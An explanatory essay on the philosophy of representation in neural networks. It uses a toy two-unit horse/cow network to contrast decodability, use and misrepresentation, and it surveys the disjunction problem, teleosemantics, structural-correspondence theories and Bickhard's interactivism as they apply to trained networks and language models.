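# How to tell what a neural network represents: decoding, use and the possibility of error

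## What it means to say that a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many simple calculating units. Researchers often say that something inside a network represents a horse, a position on a game board or the truth of a sentence. They use such claims to explain the network's answers and to find out what it has computed but does not output. But they mean different things by "represents", and evidence that is sufficient for a claim in one sense can give it almost no support in another.

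### Networks and their internal states

A neural network's calculating elements are called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's value. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the input (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), later layers use the values of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the output.

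Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such steps, the network may sort photographs very well, but no one has written down what any unit in the middle is for.

An internal state is the set of values that some of the units have while the network processes an input. It can be one value or many thousands, and it may or may not represent anything. The downstream part is the part of the network that receives the state and computes the output from it.

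The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case, and is distinct from the state that carries it. With a street map, the paper and ink are the state (philosophers say "vehicle") and the layout of the streets is the content. A researcher can read every value in a network exactly and still not know what its states represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper addressed to researchers who study how networks compute, discusses what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. Dogs are easy to rule out, since the state is presumably inactive for most of them. Cat-shaped things are harder to rule out, because every cat is also a cat-shaped thing.

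### A network with two units

Here is a made-up network small enough to check by hand. Its input is one of 100 photographs, 50 of horses and 50 of cows, and 10 of the cows are standing in the dark. Two units in the middle, u and v, matter for this example. The downstream part outputs "horse" if u is 1 and "cow" if u is 0. No connection runs from v to the output.

| Photographs | Number | u | v | Output |
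|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 50 | 1 | 1 | "horse" |
| Cows by day | 40 | 0 | 0 | "cow" |
| Cows at night | 10 | 1 | 0 | "horse" |

The network is right 90 times out of 100. All ten errors are cows at night. Does u represent horses? Does v?

### Loose and strict uses of the word

Machine learning researchers would quickly answer yes to both questions. They describe training itself as representation learning and, as Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models*, they use the word "representation" so freely that it no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. Yetman borrows the point from the philosopher William Ramsey, who says the representational theory of mind is turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If everything between input and output is a representation, then to call u a representation is to say only that it lies between input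 and output.

Cognitive scientists have a stricter standard for calling something a representation, because they use representations to explain behaviour. Yetman borrows a stock example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from any starting point and around any obstacle. A purely physical account would need a different explanation for each route, but a single explanation covers them all if the squirrel has an internal stand-in for the feeder's location. Shea goes further and holds that correct representation explains why an action succeeds and incorrect representation explains why it fails. Yetman thinks this is too strong, because a traveller can follow an accurate map in the wrong way and get lost every time. Yetman's own conditions require robust behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. On both views, whether a state counts as a representation depends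 on what it does for the system.

### Information, usability and use

Much of the confusion comes from researchers applying different standards when they use the word "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the standards used in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. They hold that each level suits its own kind of research, and they do not rank them.

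At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. Heart rate therefore represents excitement, and both u and v represent horses. This standard is easy to apply, and it lets engineers study the mathematics of internal states without first arguing about the word "represent". It is also very permissive. A cell in the visual cortex that fires at a light patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three.

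Nor does Level 1 leave any room for error. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for a cup on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has the cup in the wrong place. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the position of the cup just as reliably as anyone else's, so by the measure of information nothing has gone wrong. Misrepresentation, in which a state has the content that something is so when it is not, needs something more than dependence. (It also differs from silence. A unit that does not respond to colour at all does not misrepresent colour.)

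Level 2 requires that the information be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that some later process could read, or both. The usual test is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the network's internal state. The probe is separate from the network and doesn't change it. Most probes are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of the values and check whether it passes a threshold. This restriction matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network. The signals leaving the retina already contain the information that an object is a chair, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing, and few people would say that the retina represents chairs. Decodability is therefore the degree to which a particular kind of probe can recover the property.

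In the two-unit network, a linear probe can recover "horse" perfectly by putting all its weight on v. It can also recover "cow at night" perfectly, since u minus v is 1 for those ten photographs and 0 for the other ninety. So the network makes its mistakes even though it contains, in about the simplest possible format, the information that would prevent all of them.

Level 3 closes that gap by requiring that a state be used, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour. Researchers test for use by intervention, which means changing the state and seeing what changes afterwards. Ablation is an intervention that removes a state, or the information it carries about one property. Holding v at 0 for all the photographs leaves the output unchanged, with 90 out of 100 right, whereas holding u at 0 makes the output "cow" every time. By the Level 3 standard, v therefore represents nothing,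 even though it detects horses better than u does.

Neuroscientists have evidence of this kind for the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrically stimulating the area made people see something face-like, and others in which damage to it impaired face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. But use alone does not determine what a state represents either. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap of the tongue, yet they still disagree about whether its state represents frog food or small moving objects.

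### The disjunction problem

The dispute about the frog is an instance of a general difficulty, and u is a clear example of it. If we take u to mean "horse", it is wrong about ten of the 100 photographs, but if we take it to mean "horse or cow at night", it is wrong about none of them.

A measure of information makes the comparison exact. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as

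sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the response, and I(s; r), the mutual information, is the amount by which looking reduces it. With 50 horses and 50 cows the uncertainty about "horse" is one bit. When u is 0, the photograph is certainly of a cow and no uncertainty remains. When u is 1, which happens 60 times, the odds are 50 to 10 for a horse and 0.65 bits remain. Averaged over all the photographs that leaves 0.39 bits, so the sensitivity of u to "horse" is 0.61. Its sensitivity to "horse or cow at night" is 1. If a state means whatever it carries the most information about, u means the disjunction.

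Jerry Fodor gave this argument its standard form, the disjunction problem, in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). The paper examines theories on which a representation is about whatever causes it or correlates with it. These theories would naturally explain an error as a case where a state that means S is triggered by something else, T. But T is then one of the state's causes, and the state correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. By the theory's own rule, the state means "S or T", so it was accurate when T triggered it. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so a state that means whatever triggers it can never be wrong.

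Fodor was criticizing a theory of human thought, but one reply he considers also applies to neural networks. Fred Dretske had proposed that the learning period fixes what a state represents. Suppose that training included horses and cows, but the cows appeared only by day. During training u was 1 only for horses, so on Dretske's view it came to mean "horse", and its later responses to cows at night are errors. Fodor answers that the correlation must also cover what would have happened. A cow at night would have set off u if one had appeared in training, so training established a correlation with "horse or cow at night". One can reply that the teacher would have corrected the response. Fodor grants this, but objects that what counts as an error then depends on the teacher's intention, and an intention is itself a state with content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

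The reply is stronger for a network than for a pupil, because correcting a network is arithmetic on its weights and involves no one's intention at the moment it happens. But people did choose the labels. Whether training can supply a standard of correctness that doesn't come from those people is a question for theories that tie content to function.

Better experiments do not remove the problem. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a search for the brain's response to ripeness in apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, researchers could mistake a response to redness for a response to ripeness, so the experiment needs ripe green apples too. Similarly, a researcher who had tested u only on daytime photographs would need to add some taken at night. These would show that u is 1 for cows at night, but not whether u means "horse" and is mistaken or means "horse or cow at night"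 and is correct, because u would have the same values on either reading.

It is also ambiguous which stage of the causal chain u represents. The light, the camera and the pixels lie between the horse and the unit, and u matches a certain class of pixel patterns at least as well as it matches any class of animals. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem in *Disjunction and Distality*. They require a theory of content to solve both problems at once, which they call "the hard problem". They use this requirement to test 8 basic theories built purely on probabilities, along with 240 hybrids.

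Baker and colleagues point out that an assumption about the task can decide between the readings. If u is there to help sort horses from cows, then "horse" is the relevant reading and the ten cows at night are misrepresentations. Most people would surely describe the case this way, and this description is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix. But the assumption comes from the researcher, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a dispute with someone who describes the task differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists attempts to do better that appeal to normal conditions, natural selection, individual learning and relations among laws, and reports that none has won general agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which extends the debate to machine learning, holds that any theory of representation has to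 address the problem.

### What working scientists accept as a representation

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test whether scientists have a settled practice regarding representation, even though philosophers have no settled theory of it. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers after exclusions.

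Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which a part of the brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree": that it represents the picture, carries information about it, is about it, responds to it, processes it or identifies it. Four scenarios varied what the scientists knew. In the first, the response came from either a single neuron or a whole area. In the second, the area responded either to faces only or to houses as well. The third described either only a correlation or an area working within a larger network. In the fourth, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house.

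A very large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations, but the same people were less sure about particular cases. In the first scenario, neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain responds to the picture, processes it and carries information about it, but their average answer on "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two opposed camps. Evidence that the wider network used the response made no detectable difference to whether people would call it a representation. In the case of the house, neuroscientists and psychologists leaned against saying that the brain had misrepresented anything, contrary to Favela and Machery's prediction, while philosophers were less reluctant to say so.

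So the two conditions that philosophers care about most, use and the possibility of error, had little effect on the scientists' answers. It is less clear how much this shows. A middling answer to a short description may mean that the scientists' concept is vague, or just that they sensibly wanted more data, and they could easily have dismissed one stray response to a house as noise. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without neatly separating representations from other brain activity, and calls the case against the concept premature. Favela and Machery themselves stay neutral on whether to reform the concept or drop it.

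In a smaller, informal poll at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which of the three levels they think at and which they publish at. The answers varied widely, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they think at. Some think of representations as states in use but publish evidence only that the states are usable.

### Four questions to ask of a state

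A claim that a network represents something therefore has to be split into four questions before anyone can test it. The questions are whether a probe can decode the property from the network's state, whether the downstream part of the network uses it, whether the state can be wrong, and whether the system itself can detect the error without an observer who knows the right answer. The first three correspond closely to the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed for language models. Mark Bickhard's interactivist theory makes the fourth a condition of representing anything at all.

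The first two questions have clear answers for the two-unit network. "Horse" can be decoded perfectly from v, and the output depends only on u. The answer to the third depends on what determines the content of u. For the fourth, u is 1 and v is 0 in exactly the ten cases where the output is wrong, so comparing the two units would reveal every error, but no part of the network does this.

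## Philosophical arguments that content comes from selection and use

Whether unit u misrepresents the ten cows at night depends on what gives u its content. Many philosophers think content comes from function. On this view, a state is about horses if its function is to detect horses, even if it detects them badly. They developed the idea for frogs, bees and people. To apply it to a trained network, a researcher has to examine the training that shaped a state and the part of the network that relies on it, as well as what the state responds to.

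### Dretske's early theory and Fodor's alternative

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of carrying information, which he called indication. A state of type R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is exactly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone is at the door.

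Indication can't be the same thing as representation, because it leaves no room for error. If R indicates C, then C is the case whenever R occurs. Unit u is 1 for 60 photographs, 50 of which show horses, so the probability of a horse given that u is 1 is 0.83. By Dretske's definition, u therefore does not indicate horses but does indicate "horse or cow at night", so the disjunction problem arises again.

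Jerry Fodor's own solution relies only on how a state's causes depend on one another. Cows at night set off u because they look like horses, so if horses stopped setting off u, cows at night would stop too. But u could stop responding to cows at night and still respond to horses. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and on his theory u means "horse" and is wrong ten times. However, horses affect u only through a pattern of pixels. If the pattern stopped setting off u, horses would stop too, but if horses changed their appearance, the pattern would still set off u. By Fodor's rule, u should therefore mean the pattern. The theory also refers to an "intact" perceiver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so it needs to explain what it means for a perceiver to work properly.

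### From the function of a heart to the function of a state

Teleosemantic theories tie content to function, and they usually start with the example of the heart. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why its stopping is a failure. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be failing at anything. The standard explanation for this difference is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the noise contributed nothing. On this account, an organ's function is the effect that explains why organs of its kind persisted, so a heart can have the function of pumping blood even when it cannot pump.

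Dretske extended this to internal states in the 1980s. If evolution or learning preserved a state because it indicated horses, then indicating horses is the state's function. When a cow at night triggers the state, the state fails at that function, as a stopped heart fails at pumping. It is still about horses, so it is wrong. A state's function in this sense depends on why the state was preserved in the past, and no one need have intended it.

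Dretske found a difficulty with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. Whether this is an error depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. Evolution preserved them because they indicated oxygen-free sediment, but they did that by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. If their function is to indicate the field, they still indicated it correctly when the bar magnet was there. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn ever more ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of intermediate signals could be the content. He later dropped this as a general requirement because it would have ruled out content in innate perceptual systems.

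Combining function with strict indication creates another problem. For evolution or learning to preserve a state because it indicates horses, the state must indicate horses at the time, and the strict definition then allows no errors while the process lasts. Neural networks could hardly meet this condition, because training consists of making errors and correcting them. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, is not persuaded by Dretske or Fodor, and argues in particular that appealing to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

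### What produces a state and what consumes it

Later versions of teleosemantics differ over where to look for the function. Ruth Millikan looks for it in the consumer, the system that uses the state. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses are appropriate to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so those are what the calls represent.

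In Millikan's theory, a state represents whatever had to be true on the past occasions when using the state helped its consumer, the system that uses it, to survive or spread. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in the past this helped only when there was food where it snapped. So the frog's state represents food, and it is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet. The state need never have been reliable, as long as it matched the world often enough for the consumer to benefit. One objection is that this makes content too specific. A frog gained nothing from an infected fly, or from a fly with a crow standing nearby, so perhaps the state has to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

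Karen Neander argues that content depends instead on the producer, the system that generates the state in response to something. Evolution can only have favoured a sensitivity that frogs had, and their visual systems respond to small, dark, moving things, not to nutritional value. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, the frog's visual state is right about the pellet, but would be wrong if brain damage caused the experimenter's hand to trigger that state.

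Neander adds a rule that excludes the light in the frog's eye as the content. Evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the object's features are the content.

Paul Pietroski's example of an imaginary species, the kimu, raises a difficulty for both Millikan's theory and Neander's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see red things. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators, even though the kimu may never have seen one. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, because the kimu would run towards a red flag planted among the predators. On Neander's theory, the state represents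 red. Millikan accepts what her own theory implies about the kimu, and asks how a purely causal theory could ever allow an animal to represent something it cannot see, such as whether something is nutritious.

Applying these theories to u requires a training history, so suppose the network learned from photographs of horses and of cows by day, with correct labels. The consumer of u is the downstream part of the network. Its output "horse" reduced the error when the photograph showed a horse, so u represents horses on Millikan's theory. On Neander's theory, u represents the visible features to which training tuned it, such as a horse's shape. A cow still has a cow's shape in the dark, so u is wrong about the ten cows at night on both theories. The theories differ over a life-size plastic horse, which has the right shape but is not a horse. A researcher would count u's response to it as an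 error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

Unit v has no function and no content on either theory, even though it separates horses from cows perfectly. No connection runs from v to the output, so the error could never have adjusted its weights, and training did not preserve v for anything. If someone had cut an earlier connection, v would be more like the wings of an emu, which descend from wings that were for flying. On theories that count only recent selection, v would then have lost its function.

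### Shea's task functions

A state's consumer is often hard to identify. In a brain, many states combine to produce an action, and pathways run forwards, backwards and sideways. In a layered network, each layer takes its input from an earlier one, so the immediate consumer of a state usually produces another internal state. Nicholas Shea's account avoids the problem by starting from what the whole system does.

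Shea calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of circumstances, and some process has stabilised the behaviour that leads to it. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, deliberate design, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system itself going. The system must have internal states that carry information about conditions in the world. A state represents a condition if carrying information about that condition helps to explain how the system performs the task function.

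The last step gives a better argument about what u represents than any measure of correlation can. The network's task is to label horses and cows correctly, and it does so for 90 of the 100 photographs. Reading u as "horse" explains both the successes and the failures, because u is then accurate exactly where the label is right. If u instead represented "horse or cow at night", it would be accurate for all 100 photographs, so its accuracy could not explain why 90 labels are right and ten are wrong.

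The argument depends on the claim about the task. If training had rewarded the network for separating daylight cows from everything else, u would be performing perfectly. Shea replies that the history of stabilisation determines what the task is, so researchers can't choose it. Frances Egan is among the critics who doubt that the account is free of such choices. In a response to reviewers, Shea answers her charges that the account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and that it leaves content with no explanatory role.

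### Ramsey's demand and Yetman's answer

The charge that content explains nothing is best known from William Ramsey, who objects to calling every causal intermediary a representation. In his example, pulling a rifle's trigger moves the firing pin, which ignites the primer and fires the bullet. The pin's movement correlates with the trigger's, as the designer intended, and the cartridge responds to it. A careless theory of function would therefore imply that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger. But this adds nothing to the plain account of one part moving the next, and Ramsey demands that calling something a representation explain more than such an account does.

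The two-unit network is uncomfortably like the rifle. Pixels set u, and u sets the output. Talking about horses connects this process to the outside world. It explains why the network gives the same label to animals in different poses, whose pixels have little in common, and what goes wrong after dark. In a network this small, that is only a modest benefit.

Yetman tries to meet the demand with four conditions for large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The rival explanation Yetman considers is that the model works as a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs and can only return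 what training put in. If language models worked entirely that way, we could explain their behaviour without mentioning representations.

The evidence against look-up tables comes from tests on unfamiliar inputs. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the pairings, so that every code had a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it fell to 13%. A list of memorised pairs would not help with the rotated colours, so the model must have been using the relations between them.

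Yetman does not claim that such behaviour proves the point by itself. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have a map, may have tried every road, or may have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Telling these apart requires looking inside the system. Yetman also takes no position on what language models represent, and the conditions do not settle it. Unit u carries information about horses, which the downstream part uses to label them, but u also carries information about the category "horse or cow at night", which the downstream part uses in the same way. Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, partly because a map that is right about the motorways and wrong about everything else would serve a driver who used only motorways. This is a fair point about success, but without that requirement the conditions give no reason to prefer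 the reading "horse", on which u makes mistakes.

### What training selects for

If a network's functions determine what it represents, those functions need a source, and training is the obvious one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights of a single network step by step rather than breeding many networks and keeping the best. But u has its present weights because those weights made the output better, which is the same form of explanation as for the heart. Dretske and Shea both allow that learning can create functions without evolution.

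Wentworth and Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, recommend this approach to researchers who study the inner workings of networks. These researchers often look for a state that is active if and only if horses are present. A state that represents horses but sometimes misfires would fail this test, and they would record it as responding to several unrelated things when it was in fact mistaken. Wentworth and Petersen propose asking what training optimised a state for as well as what the state does. For u, this might mean finding out which training examples raised or lowered its incoming weights, and what the correct answers to those examples were. Wentworth does not insist that this is the right solution, only that it addresses misrepresentation, which correlational methods do not.

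Readers of the dialogue raised two good objections. The first, which is close to Fodor's reply to Dretske about the learning period, is that if no cows at night appeared in training, nothing selected against responding to them. The usual teleosemantic reply is that selection is a causal matter. The network's score improved because horses were there, and cows at night had no part in it. The second objection is harder to answer. Training acts on the whole network's output, and a network could recognise objects perfectly with units that each respond to a mixture of things, as long as the mixtures cancel out. Such a unit would have a function, but nobody could express it as "indicates horses".

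Training rewards agreement with the labels, and the labels for u came from people. If those people had mistaken mules for horses, labelling a mule "horse" would have reduced the training error, and u's function would have reflected their mistake. Fodor's worry about the teacher therefore applies to the people who wrote the labels.

A language model's first stage of training needs no human labels, because the text supplies the next word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that this stage gives a model the function of producing probable continuations. The standard of correctness depends least on human judges at this stage, but it concerns only the text, so training does not penalize the likeliest continuation for being false.

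Many models then go through a second stage of training. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Raters prefer answers partly because they are honest and helpful, so Williams concludes that the quality of an answer, including its truth, now helps to shape the model. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would predict text well but answer the question incorrectly. On Williams's view, the model's training history determines whether it is predicting text or answering questions.

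This seems too generous to the second stage. Raters would have approved of a false answer they believed as much as a true one, and an answer that exploited a quirk of the reward model would have received the same score. By the test that Williams applies to the first stage, training did not distinguish these answers from true ones. Truth led to approval, approval to a high score, and the score to the change in the weights, so each is a candidate for what training selected for. The same problem arises in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene that might have spread among antelopes because it altered their haemoglobin, which increased their oxygen uptake, let them reach higher ground and richer pasture, and so improved their health. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and the history alone does not determine which one is its function.

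The choice between producers and consumers also affects what a network's state represents. Suppose confident wording went with correct answers throughout training, and a state that responds to confident wording survived for that reason. Millikan's and Neander's theories would disagree about this state, as they do about the kimu's. It would represent correctness on Millikan's theory and confident wording on Neander's.

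The second stage more clearly gives the whole model a new task than it gives individual states new functions. A state that formed in the first stage to predict text may persist in the second because it also helps produce approved answers. It would then have acquired a new function, much as penguins' wings did when they stopped being used for flight. If later training made no use of a state, it is hard to see how that training could have given the state a new function.

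### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past, and the standard test case is Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. It talks as he does, and his friends notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning shaped it, so on a strictly historical theory its states have no functions, and it has no beliefs or perceptions.

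In a network version, someone sets the weights by rolling dice and happens to get exactly the two-unit network. It outputs "horse" for the same ten cows, but u now has no content, so it cannot be wrong about them. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different because its weights result from the training. Anyone who wanted to correct the lucky network would treat it just like the trained one, which suggests that history explains little. Mark Bickhard raises a related objection to every account that bases function on history.

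Some defenders reply that intuition is a poor guide here, as it was to what water is made of. Shea instead concedes that Swampman can gain contents without an evolutionary past. It has none when it first appears, because nothing it does yet counts as success or failure. Once it starts to act and learn from the results, feedback stabilises some of its behaviour, and contents follow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* concludes from this that language models need not have evolved in order to represent anything.

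The reply works less well for a network whose weights no longer change, because such a network will never learn from feedback. At most, the lucky network's owner might keep it running because it sorts photographs well, and that could count as stabilising its behaviour. Whether u represents horses would then depend on why the owner kept the network.

### Content from shared structure

A rival family of theories bases content on resemblance. On these theories, a map represents a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between the streets. More generally, two sets correspond in structure if one can pair their members so that relations within one set mirror relations within the other. The relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that are active when the rat is in neighbouring places are strongly connected, so connection strength mirrors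 the distance between places.

The view that content depends on shared structure is attractive for language models, because their internal states can share structure with things they have had no contact with. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text could never learn what the text is about. In their example, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus has no contact with coconuts, but its internal states might still be related to one another in the same way that coconuts and other objects are.

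But correspondences are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, meaning that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. What counts as success depends on the task, and Williams, like Shea, takes the task from the history of training, so the rival theory also relies on function.

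Unit u has very little structure. It takes only two values, which correspond equally well to any division of the photographs into two groups. Together, u and v have more structure, since the three combinations of values that occur match horses, cows by day and cows at night. But the downstream part of the network is not sensitive to the relation between u and v, so the network does not exploit this match, and only the task can single out "horse" as the content of u.

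Large models have much more structure to find. Abdou and colleagues found that the states colour words produce in several language models are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams cautions that the use of colour words in text may be arranged similarly. The models could be relying on the match with text, in which case the match with colours would be a side effect.

Williams proposes to distinguish the two by adjusting a model's internal states to fit either the real structure or the pattern of words more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, texts may mention Australia more often alongside Sydney than alongside its capital, Canberra. Improvement would mean more probable text for a model with only the first stage of training, and more accurate answers for a model that raters had helped to train.

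Chen and colleagues have carried out part of such an experiment. They shifted the internal states of two language models away from the values that matched a city's real latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. So the models were using something that corresponds to geography. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers on factual accuracy, and Williams points out that both models had gone through only the first stage of training, so the appropriate measure was how probable the answers were. They also didn't vary how well the internal states matched patterns of words, so it is unclear whether the models were relying on the arrangement of the cities or on the way people write about them.

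## The interactivist argument that content is anticipated interaction

On theories that tie content to selection, an outsider who knew enough history could tell when a frog's visual state is wrong, but the frog could not, because it has no record of what helped its ancestors. Mark Bickhard thinks this disqualifies such theories. In *Interaction and Representation*, he argues that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself can find out that the state is wrong, a requirement he calls the criterion of system-detectable error. In his own theory, interactivism, a system represents by anticipating how possible interactions with its surroundings would turn out.

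### Why a system would have to detect its own errors

The argument starts from the idea that a representation can be true or false. Bickhard thinks that if only an observer can tell which it is, it represents something only for the observer. In Morse code, his standard example, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know the letters, the dots and how they pair up. Bickhard's *Interactivism* adds a case that involves no convention. The number of neutrinos that a detector in a mine picks up depends on nuclear fusion in the sun, so physicists can use the count to learn about the fusion because they already have ways of representing both. Nothing in the count itself specifies what it corresponds to. The same is true of a brain state or network state that correlates with horses, since the brain or network has access to the state but not to the horses.

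To check such a state for error, the system would have to compare what the state is about with what is there. What the state is about depends on evolutionary history in Millikan's theory, and on what would have set off the state in other circumstances in Fodor's. A frog can inspect neither. Even if it could, it would still need to know what was in front of it, and it can know that only by representing it. This problem has the same form as the old sceptical argument that nobody can step outside their own mind to compare their beliefs with the world. Bickhard uses the argument against his rivals. He reasons that animals learn from their mistakes, so they can detect error, and any theory of content that makes this impossible must be false.

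The last step is the weakest, because learning shows that a system can register failure, but not that it has access to content. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no meal, and its brain could register this without any access to whatever makes its visual state about food. Similarly, people can tell from a fever that they are ill without knowing what the illness consists of. Millikan could therefore accept that frogs detect error, and add that they detect it by its signs. Gradient descent likewise reduces a neural network's errors whichever theory of content is true.

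Bickhard could reply that when the frog misses a meal, it can detect only that its action failed, and that it takes an observer to connect the failure with the content "food". This is a fair reply, but it works only if the failure of the action is itself the error, as his theory is designed to imply.

### How an anticipated outcome can be wrong

A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. It can flick its tongue in one of three directions or jump into the water. To choose, it needs some internal indication of which actions are available and what each would lead to. But if indicating an outcome means representing it, the interactivist theory is circular, because it explains representation by assuming it.

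Bickhard avoids this with pointers, which in programming are stored values that pick out another part of the program or its memory. One pointer picks out a routine the system could run now, and another picks out the internal state in which the routine should end. Neither has to be about anything outside the system. When the system runs the routine, it either enters that state or doesn't, and this difference can influence what it does next.

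Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, describes a minimal version. One part of the system interacts with the surroundings and finishes in state A or state B. If the system has a goal, it then runs strategy S120 after A and strategy S137 after B. This organisation implies that in surroundings that produce A, S120 will reach one of its end states. If S120 runs and reaches none of them, the implied claim is false, and the evidence is inside the system. Bickhard distinguishes this from a case in which S120 reaches an end state but does nothing for the goal. That is a practical mistake, and the claim about the surroundings was still true.

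State A gives the system what Bickhard calls contact with its surroundings, but it does not represent anything by itself. He reserves the word "content" for what the system anticipates as a result. The frog's visual processing separates scenes with a fly from scenes without one, which the frog needs in order to eat. But the frog represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat, rather than "food" or "something small, dark and moving", which are the usual answers. If the frog snaps at a pellet and does not reach the internal state that eating produces, its anticipation was false, and the frog has found this out.

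The anticipation is true only if the fly is close enough, nothing is in the way and the tongue works. The frog's readiness to act presupposes these conditions, though the frog does not represent them one by one. Someone who sits down similarly presupposes that the chair will hold.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette uses interactivism against the common claim that neurons encode features of the world, such as the angle of a sound's source. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he asks whether the angle is in degrees or radians. Neither could mean anything to the listener, who never had a chance to learn such units. Brette suggests that knowing where a sound came from means expecting, for example, that a certain eye movement would bring its source into the centre of vision. If the source doesn't appear there, the listener has detected an error.

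Brette also points out that it is unclear what would count as the anticipated state in a brain. Bickhard borrows from the theory of abstract machines, which stop in definite end states, but a brain is always active and has no obvious end states. This is less of a problem for an artificial network, because a researcher can read its values after each step of processing.

### What trained networks do on this view

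In the 1990s, Bickhard denied that neural networks, which he called connectionist nets, represent anything for themselves. A trained net sorts input patterns into classes, much like sense organs and the part of his minimal system that ends in A or B. Bickhard says that such a net doesn't represent what causes its inputs, so it cannot discover that it was wrong about the cause. Nets are still important in his account because an interacting system needs to sort its surroundings before it can anticipate anything about them. A net can therefore help to set up representations without being one.

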